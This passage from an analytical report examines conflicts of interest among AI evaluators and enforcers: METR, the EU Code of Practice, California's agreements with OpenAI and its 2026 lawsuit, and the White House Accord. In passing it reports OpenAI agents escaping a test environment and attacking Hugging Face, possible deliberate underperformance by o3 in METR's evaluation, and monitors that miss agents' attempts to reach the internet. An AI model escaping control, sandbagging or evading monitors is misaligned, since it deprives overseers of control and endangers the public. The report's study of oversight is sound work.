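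METR appears to have stricter rules about funding than about its earlier roles. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. In the published summary of its conflict policy, METR promises accurate and impartial assessments but does not mention advice on safety policies. It may therefore disclose that advice only if it regards it as a conflict.

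None of the AEF-1 questions that Bak-Coleman quotes covers whether the evaluator helped write the policy, threshold or safeguard under assessment. An additional question could cover which terms anyone at the evaluator advised on, what they recommended, and whether the developer accepted it. For Anthropic's research threshold, METR might answer in one line that it had no part in the wording, which would be useful to know.

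The disclosure question should not have a time limit. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS* as a good model for disclosing past employment. *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. After September 2027, a rule like that would no longer require METR to disclose that it helped with Anthropic's first policy in September 2023, even if Anthropic still used a threshold that METR had suggested.

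## Public authorities that negotiate and enforce AI commitments

Public authorities can fine AI companies and take them to court, whereas METR can publish an embarrassing report about Anthropic but has neither of those powers. Some of these authorities helped settle the commitments they now enforce. The European Commission organised the drafting of a code for AI developers and has enforced the law behind it since August 2026. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, their states' chief law officers, negotiated safety terms with OpenAI in 2025, and California sued the company a year later. The White House reached an accord with six companies in September 2026 but left outside auditors to check compliance.

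| Step | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's agreements with the states | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting terms | EU legislators set broad duties | Two attorneys general and OpenAI | The White House and six companies |
| Drafting | Independent chairs whom the AI Office appointed | Lawyers for both sides | The White House and the companies |
| Gathering evidence | The Commission and experts it appoints | OpenAI's safety committee, the attorneys general | An internal team and an outside auditor |
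| Deciding on breach | The Commission, with appeal to the EU's courts | A San Francisco court, under California's agreement | Nobody named |
| Imposing consequences | The Commission | The safety committee for releases, otherwise the court | The company, under a committee of its board |

### The European Commission and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must also assess and reduce them. These duties are broad, so the Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the job of arranging a code of practice that explains how to meet them.

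The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the drafts, and more than 1,000 interested parties, including the developers, commented on them. The final Code appeared in July 2025, and the Commission judged it adequate the next month. Most of the leading developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The independent chairs separate drafting from enforcement to a useful degree, since Commission officials did not write the text. But the AI Office chose the chairs, ran the process, and then helped assess the result. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

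For companies that signed the Code, the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether they follow it. Reviewing its own work is likely to bias the Commission when a company follows the Code and its model still proves dangerous, because the Commission then has to question a text that it declared adequate. If a company ignores the Code, the Commission can find a breach without criticising its own work.

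The AI Office also promised to work with signatories on compliance during the first year, and to treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. An official who explained that year what a clause required may now have to judge a company that followed the explanation.

A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, but a developer has no reason to challenge a decision in its favour. A regulation that the Commission drafted in March 2026 would partly correct this imbalance. Firms that build products on another company's model can complain about its developer, and the regulation would require the Commission to hear their views before closing a case.

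In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supports that provision but objects that the draft does not address publishing evaluation results. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. His objection is strong because leniency is hardest to detect when nobody outside the Commission knows which companies it has cleared.

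#### Experts appointed by the Commission

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under the March draft, it could demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the systems the model runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

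An expert who gets access by law, unlike METR at Anthropic, has no negotiated access agreement to defend. Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model as an example of the problems narrow access can cause. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed, and it lacked information it needed to interpret the results.

The draft is weaker on independence. The Commission must consider links such as shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts within the previous 12 months, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. The draft also does not require experts to declare their conflicts of interest, although the Commission's separate rules for its scientific panel on AI do.

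Uuk compares this with two other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, and its rules also cover consultants and advisers who had no formal contract or pay. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

All of these rules concern ties to industry, so someone who chaired a working group on the Code could satisfy them and then evaluate a developer's compliance with the chapter they wrote.

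#### METR's contract with the AI Office

Under its technical assistance contract with the AI Office, METR supports the office's "approach and technical methods for assessing loss of control risks". METR does not claim to judge any company under this contract.

But if the Commission appointed METR to evaluate one of Anthropic's models for this risk, METR would be using methods it had helped develop. It also helped with Anthropic's first safety policy, and six of its researchers now work in Anthropic's offices. The Commission would have to consider METR's arrangement with Anthropic if it counts as a contract. METR's advice on the methods would raise no issue under the draft's criteria, even though METR might be reluctant to report that the methods do not work.

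METR's free tokens from AI companies could also disqualify it under Uuk's own proposals. He wants appointed evaluators to have no current ties to any developer, and he counts arrangements for access to computing as ties. A strict reading would therefore prevent the Commission from appointing one of the most experienced evaluators of loss of control because of a tie that has little to do with self-review.

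He is much more lenient about past ties because so few people are qualified. Until August 2028, he would let experts move directly from a developer to evaluating models for the Commission. An engineer could write a company's safety policy in June 2028, resign, and begin assessing the company in July. After August 2028, any tie in the previous 12 months that created a conflict would exclude an expert. A tie to the developer under evaluation would still count for three years, but would not necessarily exclude the expert.

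Uuk also wants evaluators to wait 12 months before joining a developer, to discourage them from pleasing a future employer.

### California, Delaware and OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2025 it wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and the attorney general of either state could have objected.

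The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for promises from the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, counts 20 concessions. The coalition considered the outcome much better than OpenAI's first plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

#### The terms on releasing models

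California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four terms that bear directly on releases:

- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The corporation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
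- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend all of its board meetings.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar terms. She worked closely with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, and set out the commitments in a Statement of No Objection, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that she must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

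Unlike the promise in the invented example, these terms contain no test or threshold. They specify who may stop a release and what the directors may consider, and leave the decision to them. Anyone can check whether the committee exists, but it is much harder to check whether a director considered only the mission when approving a launch, particularly if that director sincerely believes that more revenue helps the mission.

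#### Who judges whether OpenAI has complied

The safety committee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Bonta's office monitors whether OpenAI complies with the memorandum. Senior staff of the corporation must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available twice a year. If the two sides disagree about the memorandum, the San Francisco Superior Court decides.

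The negotiator can therefore accuse OpenAI of a breach but cannot declare one. The Justice Department claimed more power in its dispute with Stolt-Nielsen, when it both accused the company and revoked the amnesty. The court protects OpenAI if the attorney general is too severe, but it does not protect the public if he is too lenient. Because the memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, critics would have great difficulty getting a court to consider a breach that Bonta ignored.

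One clause of the memorandum limits the use of a negotiator's memory. In it, the two sides agreed that the memorandum contains all their terms and that there were no other understandings, "oral or otherwise". If an official remembered OpenAI promising in a meeting to test each model for six months, that promise would not be part of the deal. A court may still hear evidence about the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, such as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes OpenAI for not explaining publicly how it interprets those words. Bonta's office should know more, because OpenAI had to send it the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

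The attorney general may also hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense. This arrangement is sensible because the attorney general chooses the experts and the company cannot withhold future work from them. But the power covers only certain transactions for which the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice, such as a sale of control, and does not extend to model releases.

Besides safety commitments, California negotiated OpenAI's agreement to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the corporation in the state, and to give notice before moving either. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that venture capital for AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A California official could therefore have a reason to go easy on OpenAI apart from wanting to defend the memorandum.

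#### What the safety committee has done

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about what would keep the nonprofit independent.

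The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has since given some evidence against Weissman's view. He testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is hard to weigh because he did not say which models these were or what the committee was worried about. The lack of resistance could mean that the corporation respects the committee, or that the committee asked for little.

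By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, had its own staff. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI was slow but had not broken its promise, because the memorandum allowed a year.

#### The lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. He announced an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued OpenAI's nonprofit and corporation on 16 November.

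The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case.

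The suit has two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Neither is for breach of the memorandum, so the case is only an indirect test of a negotiator enforcing its own agreement. The choice has a good legal reason, because the memorandum lists no penalties, while the unfair competition law lets the state seek $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

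Even that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person misled as a violation, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion for each defendant. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

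The choice of claims also spares Bonta an awkward argument about the terms he accepted. Although the committee's express power to halt models applies to releases and the attack happened during testing, the committee must also oversee safety practices in "model development". A claim under the memorandum would have forced the court to ask whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, and what the committee did. If the committee lacked both the information and the staff to act, those terms would look weak.

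He may not have been thinking of this, since a lawyer with no part in the 2025 talks would probably have preferred the statutes too. The names on the documents are also ambiguous. Elizabeth Kim signed the memorandum for Bonta's office, while the complaint lists eight other lawyers under him. Bonta is in charge of both agreements and lawsuits, and his office may have separated the two deliberately or may simply give them to different specialists.

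The complaint also bears on the claim that participants get better access. OpenAI had promised to give the office timely information about its operations. A year later, according to the complaint, it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes the general picture and says it has engaged constructively. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to stop volunteering information, so the episode does not show that the regular meetings were useless, although the relationship evidently broke down at the first serious conflict.

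#### Attorneys general with no agreement to defend

Fifteen other states, none of which had negotiated the 2025 agreements, responded to the attack on Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter in which they told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the testing that led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe.

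The fifteen outsiders offer a rough comparison with California. They demanded a halt at once, while Bonta investigated for about three months and then sued. Nothing in this comparison suggests that taking part in the negotiations made him lenient. But a letter takes much less work than a lawsuit, and Bonta has more authority over a company headquartered in his state. The fifteen are also Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so they may disagree about regulation for reasons unrelated to the memorandum.

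Bonta's office also enforces promises that it did not negotiate. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI responded in May 2026 by publishing a second framework weaker than its existing one. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally and provides for evaluations by outside parties. The newer one mostly covers external releases and provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

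This comparison comes from a critic of OpenAI, but it shows a real drawback of keeping the enforcer out of the drafting. A company that writes its own enforceable promise can choose "may" where an attorney general who took part could have insisted on "must".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

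Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside assessment and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clause on outside assessment, under which the company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

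The clause does not specify who selects the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. So each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

The words "as intended" give the companies even more freedom. If a company intends a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to reach the internet, a monitor that catches half is operating as intended. An auditor that helped design the monitor would understand the intention well, but would also be checking its own work. Accountants' rules address this ordinary kind of self-review, but the Accord does not prohibit it.

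Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, raises the same problem in *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune. She writes that the companies agreed to independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. She mentions the case of an evaluator that helped design the controls under review.

Desai has a commercial interest in this issue, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. She is right that the published clause lacks definitions. Her suggested remedies call for more caution, because minimum qualifications and accreditation would favour established firms like hers over a nonprofit such as METR. She concedes that technical evaluators understand models in ways that assurance professionals may not.

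The companies also agreed to meet and set "standards and best practices". Any of their auditors who help with this will write some of the criteria they later apply. Unusually, the White House negotiated the promises and then gave itself no stated role in judging them. Trump said he was considering a committee of ten to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

### Whom the independence rules would exclude

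Article 31 of the EU's AI Act is stricter than the Accord or the draft rules for the Commission's experts. It governs the outside bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems, so it does not apply to evaluations under the Code of Practice. These bodies, their top managers and their assessors may not be directly involved in the "design, development, marketing or use" of high-risk systems. They must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy.

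The analyst who proposed the 20% threshold in the hypothetical commitment did not design the model, so the wording on design and development would not apply. If the developer had hired the analyst as a consultant, the rule on consultancy probably would. If the analyst had instead proposed the figure as a member of a public committee, without payment from the developer, only the general wording on independence of judgement could exclude the analyst, and a court might well find that this wording did not.

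Article 31 encourages certifying bodies to help write general standards. They must take part in European standards organisations, send a representative or at least keep up to date with the relevant standards. EU legislators evidently saw more benefit than danger in this involvement. That is consistent with the European human rights court's tolerance of Dutch judges who had advised on a general planning law.

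| Rule | Would it exclude someone who built or advised on the system? | Would it exclude someone who only helped write the commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 of the AI Act | Yes, including through consultancy | Probably, if the developer hired them as a consultant; otherwise doubtful |
| Draft EU rules for appointed experts | Not automatically; the Commission considers recent contracts and other links | No, if they had no such link to the developer |
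| European Medicines Agency's approach, applied to AI | Yes, for three years, if the work was for the company | Yes, if they advised the company, even unpaid; no, if they advised the authority |
| White House Accord | Unclear, because "independent" has no definition | Unclear, for the same reason |

The medicines agency's approach comes closest to covering METR's past advice to developers, because it does not depend on a contract or a fee. None of the approaches would clearly cover advice to a public authority. An expert who persuaded the AI Office to adopt a particular test could later judge whether that test works, and would not have to declare the earlier advice.

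### The dispute over continuity

The authorities can argue necessity more convincingly than most private monitors can. Bonta had primary responsibility under California law for supervising charities before he negotiated any commitments, and the AI Act makes the Commission responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Neither has a competitor that could take over, so disqualifying them would leave the commitments with no public enforcer. Any separation therefore has to come from dividing their staff or giving the final decision to a court.

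Public authorities also won these commitments because they had the power to enforce. OpenAI accepted limits on its directors because two attorneys general could object to its plans. A negotiator with no power to object, investigate or sue would probably have won fewer concessions. Tyler Whitmer, who campaigned against the original restructuring, calls the agreements "additional hooks" for the attorneys general in *OpenAI*, an interview with 80,000 Hours. His support is notable because he was not defending a deal of his own.

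Critics of continuity can point to Bonta's promise not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, which he made on the condition that the company's information was accurate, while reserving all his other rights. If he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could reopen the matter, but he would be admitting that he had approved one of the largest corporate restructurings in the country on bad information. His successor would find that easier to admit. Unwinding the restructuring after investors had bought shares would be extremely disruptive whoever did it.

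Secrecy makes this worse because Bonta's office can meet OpenAI every quarter without publishing what it learns, so the public cannot tell whether the office is being patient or neglectful. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the safety committee used its powers and what it knew about the July attack. The attorneys general could ask the same questions in their regular meetings, but the coalition can read the answers only if somebody publishes them.

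The critics' case is much weaker for terms that need no interpretation. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who serves on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's. Anyone can check whether it met that deadline by comparing the two boards' members, so it makes no difference who negotiated the clause.
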